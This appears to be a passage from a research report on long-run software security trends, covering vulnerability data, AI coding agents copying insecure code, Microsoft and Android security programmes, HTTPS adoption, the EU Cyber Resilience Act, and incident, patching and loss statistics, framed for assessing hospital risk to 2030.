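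The kinds of flaw reported have not changed much either. Gueye and Mell studied 118,173 vulnerabilities published in the National Vulnerability Database from 2005 to 2019, and classified them by how an attacker can use them, not by the programming mistake behind them. Throughout the period, most flaws allowed attacks over a network, were fairly easy to exploit and did not require the attacker to log in. Gueye and Mell call this landscape "almost static" and think it shows that the software industry has done poorly at correcting common flaws.

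That conclusion is slightly too strong. The proportions would also stay the same if every kind of flaw became rarer at the same rate, and the catalogue covers new products each year as well as old ones. Still, if developers had been eliminating the easy flaws, the share of hard ones in reports should have grown, and it did not.

### Code written by AI

The evidence so far concerns code that people wrote. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), Google reports that coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and test programs on their own, now generate 75 per cent of its new code.

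Studies of real projects give conflicting results on whether agents write less secure code than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared changes that agents and people proposed to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. It searched for eight kinds of suspicious pattern and found at least one in 2.9 per cent of the agents' proposals and 4.6 per cent of the people's. But *SWE-chat* (2026), which recorded how developers work with agents, found that changes written almost entirely by agents introduced flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone.

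The two studies used different scanners, and neither confirmed that attackers could exploit what it found. They also examined different kinds of work. The agents in Kraishan's study proposed changes to projects with some public following, and their users may have given them small, well-defined tasks. Suspicious patterns appeared in 9.5 per cent of changes by Claude Code and 1.6 per cent of those by Cursor, but the typical Claude Code change was several times longer, so there was more code to flag.

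Other figures are hard to interpret without a human comparison. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, found no identifiable flaw in 87.9 per cent of the AI-written code they collected, mostly from ChatGPT. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites laboratory tests in which 45 per cent of samples failed and newer models did no better. Sun and colleagues, citing other tests, write that newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities, though still a fair number. Because the models change every few months, none of these rates is a reliable estimate for 2030.

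A finding about how agents come to write flaws may last longer. Sun and colleagues removed code from places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once occurred, and asked agents to write it again. The agents did each task in two copies of the project. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one copy, for instance because it checked the size of its data, and less secure in the other. Across 20 such pairs, the share of secure answers was on average 35.4 per cent lower when the similar code was less secure. Every agent tested was affected, including ones that ran on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

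The size of this effect depends heavily on the task. In 96 simpler tasks, where agents wrote a new web application beside existing ones, insecure neighbours reduced the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4 per cent. The effect was still in the same direction, so agents may now copy an old flaw that nobody fixes. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) similarly found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated software projects. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review insecure code they had written, the agents identified the flaw in about 70 per cent of cases, so a separate review before each change goes in might remove much of the harm.

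### Old flaws and new ones together

*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reads the OpenBSD results as a sign that mature code improves while new code keeps refilling the supply of flaws. A simple model shows what this would mean for an assessor who has to look ahead to 2030:

N(t) = aL + (N₀ − aL) × e^(−t/L)

N₀ is the number of flaws today, a is the number that developers add each year, L is the average lifetime of a flaw in years, and N(t) is the number left after t years.

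Suppose a program that hospitals use has 200 flaws in 2026, and that flaws last four years on average, as in the eleven open-source projects. If developers added no new flaws, about 74 would be left in 2030. If they add 50 a year, the number stays at 200, because they also fix 50 a year. If AI lets them write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, they add 100 a year and the number rises to about 326 by 2030. To keep it at 200, people would have to find and fix flaws twice as fast.

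An assessor can expect a well-maintained program to lose many of its present flaws by 2030, but cannot infer that the program will be safer. Its safety depends at least as much on how many new flaws developers add, and the data up to 2020 show no clear fall in that number. The number can fall, as it did in Android after Google began writing new code in memory-safe languages.

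## Changes in practice that measurably reduced vulnerability

Code that improves slowly over many years usually does so for several reasons at once. To identify a cause, researchers need a case where a company or industry changed its practice on a known date, so they can compare the same measure before and after. A similar product or protection that did not get the change also helps, because other things will have changed in the same years. Three cases come close to this: Microsoft after 2002, Android after 2019, and web encryption, which can be compared with a protection that hardly spread.

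### Microsoft and the internet worms

Between 1999 and 2004, a new worm disrupted large parts of the internet every few months. In 2001, Code Red used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server to infect more than 300,000 computers, as eWeek reported. In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in about ten minutes. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that the investment bank where he worked had to disconnect from the internet for a week to install the fix, despite its strong security team. Nearly all computers had the same flaws, so the worms did not have to trick anyone or learn much about their targets. Healey cites an estimate that the worms caused more than $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars.

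Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in the company's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the Code Red and Nimda worms led some customers to reconsider using its web server. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all staff a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted in full. He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. He wanted this because Microsoft was about to stake its future on .NET, a platform for online services, and he thought customers would not use it unless they trusted the company's software.

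More than 8,500 engineers then stopped their normal work for two months to examine the Windows code. *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reports that this had cost over $100 million by July. InternetNews' *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* gives larger figures: ten weeks, $200 million and about 11,000 engineers trained. These may cover more than Windows.

Microsoft turned this emergency effort into a permanent process, described in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005). Designers list the ways someone might attack each component. Programmers scan their code with tools that recognise common mistakes, and testers feed it malformed data. Features that few people need are off by default. A central team that did not develop the product reviews it before release.

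Windows Server 2003 was the first operating system to go through most of this. Microsoft issued 9 security bulletins rated critical or important for it in its first 320 days on sale, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server over the same period, a fall of 78 per cent. In a later interview with Microsoft's press office, Howard put the fall in critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year at 63 per cent. The second figure is probably the better guide, because one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, and in October 2003, about halfway through the 320 days, Microsoft began releasing fixes once a month, which made it easier to combine them.

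Other factors may explain part of the fall. Few customers had installed the new system in its first year, so people looking for flaws may have concentrated on older versions. Microsoft also had no formal severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, and rated those bulletins afterwards. Lipner and Howard thought it premature to claim conclusively that the new process worked, because the numbers were small and the periods short. By 2003, however, the worms had drawn many more people into looking for flaws in Windows, which should have raised the count for the newer system.

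The web server that Code Red had attacked gives stronger evidence. Attackers had strong reason to examine its successor, yet in two years Microsoft issued only one bulletin for it, about a component that was off by default. Microsoft also issued fewer bulletins for SQL Server and Exchange after similar reviews. That evidence is weaker because it follows the same product over time, and reports of old flaws can fall as a product ages anyway, as they did in OpenBSD.

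Releasing safer products did not immediately make customers safer. *Viewpoint* (2003), a trade-magazine column written at the release of Windows Server 2003, predicted that such systems would take several years to reach even half of the servers in use, and a few years longer on desktop machines. Two more large worms, MyDoom and Sasser, spread in 2004. That August, Microsoft released a free update for Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default to block unwanted incoming connections.

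Microsoft deserves only part of the credit for the end of the worm era. Healey also points to the growth of the security industry, which Chinese spying did much to spur, and to a change in the attackers. From the middle of the decade, professional criminals and intelligence agencies became more active, and they relied more on quiet intrusions. The fall in the number of worms therefore partly reflects a change in what attackers wanted rather than in how hard machines were to infect.

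James Forshaw, who has studied Windows security since about 2002, wrote in Microsoft's anniversary collection that exploitable bugs are "definitely harder" to find than they were twenty years earlier, but that there are more places to look. An assessor estimating the effort needed to break one old component should therefore allow for a real improvement, but she can't assume that a whole system improved by as much.

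### Android and memory-safe languages

Microsoft mostly tried to find mistakes before attackers did, whereas Google's Android team adopted programming languages that prevent memory-safety errors. Around 2019, it began moving new work from C and C++ to Java, Kotlin and later Rust. It left most of the old code alone, apart from fixing bugs.

The table shows what followed. The shares and counts of memory flaws come from Google's *Memory safe languages in Android 13* (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The last column is calculated from the other two.

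| Year | Memory flaws as a share of all Android vulnerabilities | Memory flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 | about 70 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 | about 151 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | about 114 |
| 2025 | Under 20% | Not published | Not known |

Memory flaws fell as a share of the total partly because people reported more flaws of other kinds. If those had stayed at 70 a year, memory flaws would still have made up 55 per cent of the total in 2022. The number of memory flaws is a better measure. It fell by 62 per cent from 2019 to 2022 and by about 84 per cent from 2019 to 2024, despite rising slightly in 2023, when Google received an unusually large number of reports.

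The total number of Android vulnerabilities stayed at around 20 a month at first, from 2019 to 2022. Phones still became safer than that total suggests, because memory flaws are more dangerous than most. In 2022 they made up 36 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities but 86 per cent of the critical ones and 89 per cent of those that attackers could exploit remotely.

It may seem odd that Google could achieve this without rewriting old code, which still made up most of Android in 2024. The reason is that fixes steadily remove old flaws, as in the model from the previous section, so the total falls once developers stop replacing them. Suppose a program has 1,000 memory flaws, each lasting 2.5 years on average, and that developers add 400 a year, just enough to replace those they fix. Five years later, the program would have:

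- 1,000 flaws if nothing changes.
- About 932 if developers remove half of the old flaws in one enormous review but go on adding 400 a year.
- About 222 if they leave the old code alone but add only 40 a year, because nine-tenths of the new flaws no longer occur.

The big review achieves little in the long run because new flaws soon replace the old ones. Google ran a more realistic simulation, in which the program doubles in size every six years and developers take ten years to move new work to memory-safe languages. Memory flaws in the simulation still fell sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

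This depends on people continuing to look for the old flaws. Google's November 2026 security bulletin fixed a critical buffer overflow in code that makes preview images. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the component carries a copyright date of 2017, although nobody has established when the flaw appeared. The same bulletin fixed 216 flaws, roughly ten times the monthly number in 2019–2022. People now use AI to search code, and published vulnerabilities of all kinds rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The increase in fixes therefore does not mean that Android became ten times less safe, and anyone who extends the table to 2026 will have to allow for AI-assisted searching.

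Google considered other explanations for the fall. In the same years, it had added tools that catch memory errors while programs run and had tested its old code more heavily. It argues that these can't explain most of the fall, because other projects used the same tools and their mix of flaws barely changed. This comparison makes the Android evidence stronger than the Microsoft evidence, although Google does not name the projects. Another possible explanation is that people lost interest in Android's memory flaws, but such flaws are valuable to attackers, and reports of other flaws were rising.

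Vander Stoep, who works on Android security, reports that by late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which its developers had found one potential memory vulnerability, before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The ratio is probably too favourable to Rust, because people have had much longer to search the older code, and one flaw is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But even if the older code's true rate were a hundred times lower, Rust's rate would still be fifty times lower than that.

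Memory-safe languages spread partly because they saved developers time. If they had slowed developers down, managers would have had to insist on them every year. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and that the team withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. By 2025, Google's own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android.

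Elsewhere the change has hardly begun. The modem in Google's own Pixel phones still has tens of megabytes of C and C++ code, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, found in 2024 that more than half of critical open-source projects used memory-unsafe languages.

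### Web encryption and signed domain names

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. It dates from the mid-1990s, but for nearly twenty years mostly banks and shops used it. By Google's count, Chrome loaded 30 to 45 per cent of pages over HTTPS in 2015, depending on the type of device. By about 2020 the figure was 95 to 99 per cent, and it has changed little since.

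Two events had drawn attention to the danger of leaving traffic unencrypted. In 2010, a free program called Firesheep let anyone on a shared wireless network take over other people's accounts on popular sites. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much unencrypted traffic the intelligence agencies were collecting.

Encrypting a website also became cheaper and easier. A site needs a certificate, a file used to verify its identity, and owners used to have to buy one and install it by hand. At the end of 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service with corporate sponsors, began to issue certificates free and automatically, and hosting companies could then switch on encryption for all their customers. Browser makers also put pressure on sites that remained unencrypted, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

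These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Google's measure gives most weight to popular sites, so a few large companies could raise it substantially by switching to HTTPS. Encryption protects only the connection, so a hospital's website can use HTTPS and still run on a server with many known vulnerabilities.

By contrast, DNSSEC, the system for signing domain names, spread slowly. The domain name system turns a website's name into the numerical address of a computer. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that attackers could easily plant false entries and so send visitors to the wrong computer. DNSSEC, which dates in its present form from 2005, lets the owner of a name sign its entries so that servers looking up the name can detect forgeries. The internet's administrators began signing the top level of the system in 2010 and .com in 2011. More than ten years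 later, owners had signed only about one .com name in twenty, and about a third of internet users relied on servers that check the signatures.

The owner of a domain name bears nearly all the burden of signing it with DNSSEC. An error can make the site unreachable for everyone whose DNS server checks signatures, as happened to the messaging company Slack in 2021. Visitors benefit only if their DNS servers check signatures, and the operators of those servers have little reason to check while few names are signed. Browsers do not warn about unsigned names, and most companies that sell names leave signing turned off.

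DNSSEC may also have spread slowly because HTTPS makes it less necessary. If an attacker sends a visitor to the wrong computer, HTTPS will usually reveal it, because that computer lacks the right certificate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because HTTPS works the same way in the Netherlands as everywhere else, and more than half of all .nl names now carry signatures. The organisations that run the Dutch and Swedish domains offered discounts on signed names, and companies that sell names then signed them in bulk. The discount is probably the main reason the Dutch rate is higher.

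### Who pays and who benefits

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people who could protect a system do not suffer when it fails. One of his examples was cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, customers usually had to show that the bank was wrong, so British banks became careless and had more fraud, though they may well have spent more on security.

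In another example, attackers take over people's computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. The economist Hal Varian had observed that people might pay for software to protect their own files, but would hardly pay a dollar to stop their machine from attacking somebody else. Anderson also explained why software companies neglected security at first. The company that wins a market early tends to keep it, because customers find it expensive to leave. Companies therefore have an incentive to release a product quickly, make it easy for other developers to use, and add security after they have won the market.

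This fits Microsoft fairly well, since the company had already won its main markets when Gates wrote his memo. But it had dominated desktop computing for years without making security its highest priority. The worms probably explain the timing, because they turned customers' losses into a threat to Microsoft's next product. On the web, Let's Encrypt and the browser makers changed the incentives by paying part of the cost and making insecure sites look bad. DNSSEC spread where somebody paid for it, and Android's developers benefited from the change themselves.

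Large losses lead to fixes only if the people who lose money can put pressure on the people who can fix the problem. A hospital with a single supplier for a scanner can't easily threaten to leave. Even a willing supplier may be unable to deliver the fix. The maker of a browser that updates itself can send fixes straight to users, but each phone manufacturer has to adapt Google's Android fixes and send them out. Cybernews reports that 43.6 per cent of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes, so their users miss part of the improvement in the table.

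All three improvements also depended on a few very influential companies. When Microsoft switched on a firewall or Chrome added a warning, hundreds of millions of people got the change without having to decide anything. The same concentration has dangers. Worms spread so quickly because most computers ran the same software, and in July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including many in hospitals. For an assessor, this means protection on widely used platforms can improve within a few years, but may improve least where equipment is specialised and each owner has to act separately.

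### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Legislators can make suppliers responsible for security where the market does not. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the European Union that can connect to another device or a network. It came into force in December 2024, and its duties take effect in two main stages under the text adopted that year.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

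The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

- Sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings.
- Provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.
- Install those updates automatically by default where this is appropriate, while letting users opt out.

The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

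The Act addresses several causes of weak security by making suppliers pay for updates and requiring protection to be on by default. There is no before-and-after evidence of its effect yet, and that effect will depend on how strictly national authorities enforce it. Its ban on known vulnerabilities does not directly address zero-days. Poll's *Two decades of secure software development* describes a large and confusing set of security standards, including one framework that drew on 25 earlier documents. A manufacturer could follow a standard on paper and still release poor code.

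Even with good enforcement, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would take time to change a hospital's defences. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from its main duties unless someone substantially modifies them, although its reporting duties still apply. If a European hospital replaces a tenth of its covered equipment each year, only about 30 per cent of that equipment will fall under the main duties at the end of 2030. The Act excludes medical devices covered by the EU's separate medical-device rules, so it will do least for bedside machines, which already tend to have the oldest protection.

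### Gains that reversed

In 2020 the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to plan the country's cyber defence, published a long list of recommendations. Its successor, CSC 2.0, has checked every year how many the government has carried out. The 2025 assessment was the first to find a reversal, with nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations losing that status, according to *America's Cyber Resiliency in 2025* (2025), the record of an event at FDD, the think tank that runs the project.

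Senator Angus King, the commission's co-chair, said CISA had shrunk from about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 to 2,200. He also said the administration appeared to have cancelled a planned security label for household devices and was talking about shifting responsibility for cyber defence to states and cities. Mark Montgomery, who directs CSC 2.0, added that a federal programme of cybersecurity grants to states and cities was expiring at the same time. Jiwon Ma, the lead author, judges each recommendation by whether officials have acted on it, Congress has put it into law, and it has steady funding. She thought the government was good at setting up new offices but had not kept thinking about what they needed as they grew.

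The figure measures what the government did, not how hard American computers are to break into. Former commission members are also judging how well others have followed the commission's advice, so they may treat any departure from it as a loss. However, cutting a third of CISA's staff within a year is a large change by any standard.

A company's security can also get worse again after it has improved. In 2023 Chinese spies read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's online service. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told staff to put security ahead of new features, much as Gates had in 2002. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members.

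Some improvements are easier to lose than others. Android's existing Rust code will stay memory-safe even if Google cuts its security budget, and browsers will keep warning about unencrypted pages unless someone removes the warning. But a government agency that helps hospitals and a company's team of reviewers both need money and staff every year. An assessor can therefore reasonably expect protection already built into widely used products to last until 2030, but should put less weight on protection that depends on annual budgets or current leaders' priorities.

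## Records of incidents, losses and response times

Safer software helps an organisation only if attackers then break in less often or do less damage. Researchers check this using records of how long intruders in real organisations went unnoticed, how fast staff installed fixes, how many incidents became public and what those incidents cost. Most of these records come from companies that sell security, and they conflict on whether security is improving.

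### Healey and Jain's framework

In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) use three groups of indicators that Healey proposed in 2024: threat, vulnerability and consequence (which he then called "impact"). They define "winning" as a lasting shift of system-wide advantages away from attackers. For each group, they ask what defenders would expect to see if they were winning, and compare the figures with that.

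A single figure is often ambiguous. Google counted 97 zero-days in use by attackers in 2023, over 50 per cent more than in 2022. The rise could mean that security got worse, or that defenders were fixing known flaws quickly, so attackers needed more zero-days. Other figures, such as patching times, help to interpret the count. Healey, Jain and Dab (2024) concede in *Is Defense Winning?*, an earlier version of the framework, that the data are too poor for rigorous tests, so they look for separate sources that show the same trend.

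The reasoning in the threat group is that when easy methods such as logging in with stolen passwords or tricking staff stop working, attackers have to exploit flaws instead. They lose their foothold sooner and must keep rebuilding the servers they attack from. Criminal groups then earn less, so small ones close or merge and recruits become harder to find.

The vulnerability group covers the state of the software and its upkeep. If developers improve their whole process, serious flaws should become rarer and no single kind should dominate. If users install fixes quickly, old flaws should become useless to attackers. In the consequence group, Healey and Jain expect fewer deaths, smaller losses and fewer incidents, especially ones that hit thousands of victims at once.

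In July 2025 they found improvement in threat and vulnerability, but among the measures of consequence only insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents were clearly falling. They suggest that pressure from defenders may have driven out the weakest criminals and left "fewer but fiercer predators". The security writer Bruce Schneier summed up their conclusion as "we're doing better than we think" in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025). He had previously been able to give only a vague answer when asked whether attackers or defenders were winning.

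Another explanation is that the groups cover different organisations. Much of the favourable evidence comes from companies that pay for investigations, code scans or test break-ins, while the counts of incidents and losses include many organisations that pay for none of these. Leading organisations could have improved while trailing ones got worse.

### How quickly defenders notice intruders

Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before someone detects them. The best-known series comes from Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients. Healey and Jain put the median dwell time at more than 400 days in 2011. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives 146 days for 2015, 10 for 2023, 11 for 2024 and 14 for 2025. Two other data sets also show large falls, but IBM's shows a much smaller one.

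Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise largely to more cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 per cent the year before.

A change in the mix of cases can raise the median time to detection even if nobody becomes slower. Suppose investigators handle nine criminal break-ins, which the victims noticed after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 days. The median is 10 days. If the investigators also take on four spying cases that each took 122 days to notice, the median rises to 14. But in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's announcement of the report, Kutscher (2026) writes that the rise likely reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. For a hospital, whose main worry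 is ransomware gangs rather than spies, this would be worse news than a change in the mix of cases.

The series also leaves out undetected intruders. If a company buys better detection tools and discovers a spy who arrived two years ago, the median rises. According to Mandiant, attackers who used one back door, BRICKSTORM, stayed for 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such a long intrusion, they can't tell how the attacker got in.

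A short dwell time isn't always a success either, because sometimes the victim learns of the break-in from the attackers, as happened in 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025. Healey checked for this and still found a long-term fall in dwell time. A more direct sign of progress is that victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52 per cent of all Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2024.

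Criminals have also become faster. Often one group breaks in and another carries out the ransomware attack. The median time between the break-in and the handover to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks the groups now arrange the handover in advance instead of selling access afterwards. Defenders may therefore still be too late even if they detect break-ins sooner.

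### Patching times

Until 2024, several measures of how well organisations find and fix flaws were improving. Healey and Jain cite data from Cobalt, which breaks into clients' systems to test them. The median time its clients took to fix serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024, and the share of its findings that were serious fell from 20 to 11 per cent. They also cite Veracode, which scans software for customers. In 2010, 23 per cent of the applications it scanned had none of the flaws on a standard list of the ten most critical web risks. That share rose to 32 per cent in 2020 and 52 per cent in 2025. The slow rise up to 2020 is consistent with the other studies of new code up to that year, which found little or no improvement.

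Patching then got slower in 2025. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Verizon, which sells network and security services, studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with them. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports three changes from 2024 to 2025:

- The share of these flaws that organisations fully fixed fell from 38 to 26 per cent.
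- The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days.
- The median number that an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16.

A typical organisation seems to have fixed about four flaws in both 2024 and 2025, since 38 per cent of 11 and 26 per cent of 16 are both about four. It would have left about seven open in 2024 and twelve in 2025. These are rough estimates, because they multiply a median by an overall share.

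*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws the same conclusion from over a billion records of fixes that Qualys, which sells patching tools, supplied to Verizon. The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it stayed at 9 days. Verizon's figure is much longer, at 43 days, probably because Verizon counts the time until an organisation has fixed the flaw on every machine. The number of cases to fix, counting each flaw on each machine separately, grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

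Abbasi reports that 27 per cent of cases were still open after four weeks in 2024. The share rose to 35 per cent in 2025, about the same as in 2023. In the first of the four years it was about 45 per cent, calculated from his totals. The rise in 2025 therefore reversed only a year or two of progress. Healey and Jain wrote just after 2024, which turned out to be the best year in this series.

Abbasi argues that more staff and more of the current tools won't close the gap, and that organisations need automated repair. He works for a company that would profit if they adopted it. He doesn't say how many machines Qualys scanned each year, so part of the eightfold growth may come from added customers. Still, attackers can use a hospital's unfixed flaws whether its staff slowed down or couldn't keep up with a growing number of them.

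### Two readings of a shorter time to exploit

Time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack. Google instead counts from the release of the fix, and its average fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 days in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. The 2025 estimate means that attacks began, on average, a week before the fix was released.

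A few flaws exploited long before their fixes can make the average negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the fix. Suppose they exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and one flaw 115 days before it. The average is −7 days, although fast patching could have helped with nine of the ten. An assessor would do better with two figures, the share of flaws that attackers exploit as zero-days and the median time from fix to exploitation for the rest.

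Healey and Jain suggest that the fall up to 2023 may be a good sign, because attackers have to use new flaws sooner if companies patch faster. But attackers may instead have become better at writing exploits. If faster patching explains the fall, patching times should have fallen too, and attackers should get less out of known flaws. If better exploit writing explains it, patching times needn't have changed, and more break-ins should start with an exploit.

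Up to 2024 the evidence is compatible with either reading, since patching was getting faster. The 2025 figures favour faster attackers:

- Patching slowed down while time to exploit kept falling.
- Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw. The share a year earlier was 20 per cent. Verizon puts part of the speed-up down to AI.
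- Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

In Healey and Jain's framework, a move from stolen passwords to exploits counts as progress, because exploiting a flaw is supposed to be harder. This reasoning no longer holds if exploiting flaws has become easy. Attackers also still trick people into giving them access. Mandiant found that email phishing fell from 14 to 6 per cent of break-ins between 2024 and 2025, but fraudulent phone calls rose to 11 per cent.

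Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) shows the opposite trend, with known vulnerabilities causing 25 per cent of the losses on this insurer's policies in late 2024 and only 7 per cent in 2026. These figures don't directly contradict Verizon's, which count breaches rather than money lost. The share could also have fallen because other losses grew. And companies with cyber insurance may patch better than most, since insurers can refuse to cover those that patch poorly.

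Records differ on how attackers most often get in. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploits overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Exploits have ranked first in Mandiant's cases for six years in a row, but stolen or misused accounts still ranked first in 2024 in the public incidents collected by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm.

### Incidents and losses

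The longest series on consequences is Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which covers 2008 to 2024. Over that period, incidents that became public rose from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000, which Healey and Jain describe as a 6.5-fold increase. The inflation-adjusted median loss rose 15.2-fold, from $190,000 to $2.9 million.

The overall median combines kinds of incident with very different trends. For ransomware, the median loss rose about twentyfold, to $3.2 million. For other break-ins, it only doubled, and the threshold for the most expensive tenth fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024. For accidental leaks and misuse by staff, the median fell by 95 per cent. Retailers' losses also fell steeply, which Cyentia thinks may be due to chip cards and stricter rules on card data.

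Changes in disclosure law help explain the incident count, because as more places required companies to report leaks of personal data, more incidents became public, many of them minor. Such laws can't explain the higher median loss, because adding minor incidents lowers the median. But Cyentia takes its loss figures from sources such as lawsuits and company filings, which probably over-represent expensive cases.

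Figures from 2025 and 2026 mostly show losses still rising. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million, up 12 per cent in a year. Part of the increase came from spending on detecting and investigating breaches, so a more thorough response can raise the recorded cost of a breach. The FBI's figures as of 2025 show that reported losses rose sharply while complaints fell. Many of those complaints concern fraud that involves no computer break-in.

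The evidence on ransomware is mixed. Its share of the breaches in Verizon's data rose from 44 to 48 per cent, but 69 per cent of victims refused to pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to almost $140,000. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, had already found that the gangs' total revenue fell by 35 per cent in 2024. Counts of victims are less reliable, because gangs repost old thefts and invent new ones to look more successful.

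Healey and Jain also looked for signs of harm to whole countries. They found no states of emergency over cyber incidents before 2015 and a growing number since. In 2024, senior White House officials met daily for more than a week over a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine. Few if any incidents got that much attention when Healey worked at the White House from 2003 to 2005. The difference may be partly that officials now take such incidents more seriously. Healey and Jain found no solid data on deaths, the consequence that matters most for a hospital.

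### Large and small firms

Cyentia estimates that a typical firm's chance of at least one incident within a year rose from 2.5 per cent in 2008 to 9.3 per cent in 2024. The chance more than doubled for firms with less than $100 million in revenue and fell by about a third for those with more than $100 billion, although the study's summary gives the fall as 50 per cent.

Large firms still have far more incidents each. In Cyentia's data, the largest firms had about 15,000 times as many incidents per firm as the smallest at the start of the period, and about 1,200 times as many at the end. Part of that difference must come from reporting, because a break-in at a small supplier may never become public, as one at a well-known company would. Ransomware gangs have reduced this reporting gap somewhat by publishing the names of victims who won't pay, which could account for some of the rise among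 small firms.

Cyentia has no data on the causes and offers only guesses. Criminals may have moved to easier targets, or small firms may have put more of their business online than they could protect. Large firms have bigger security budgets and face more pressure from regulators.

A regional hospital is much closer to the small firms than to the largest ones, so the assessor shouldn't assume it has improved as the largest firms have. Cyentia estimates that a typical healthcare organisation has a 9.1 per cent chance of an incident each year. But American hospitals have had to report large leaks of patient data since 2009, and industries with weaker reporting rules may look safer than they are.

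### Dividing by the size of the internet

The political scientist Eric Jardine argued in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (2015) that raw counts of cybercrime exaggerate the danger, because the internet keeps growing. A city whose population doubles will probably have more burglaries even if each home is as safe as before. When he divided the counts by measures of the internet's size, such as its number of users or websites, the trends looked better.

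The main objection is that people suffer the total harm, not the rate. In a simple form:

total harm per year = number of targets × incidents per target × loss per incident

If the number of hospitals online doubles and each has a quarter fewer incidents, every hospital is safer but total harm rises by half. A hospital can therefore use Jardine's rate to judge its own risk, but an assessor estimating how much damage an AI system could do across a country would need to multiply the rate by the number of targets.

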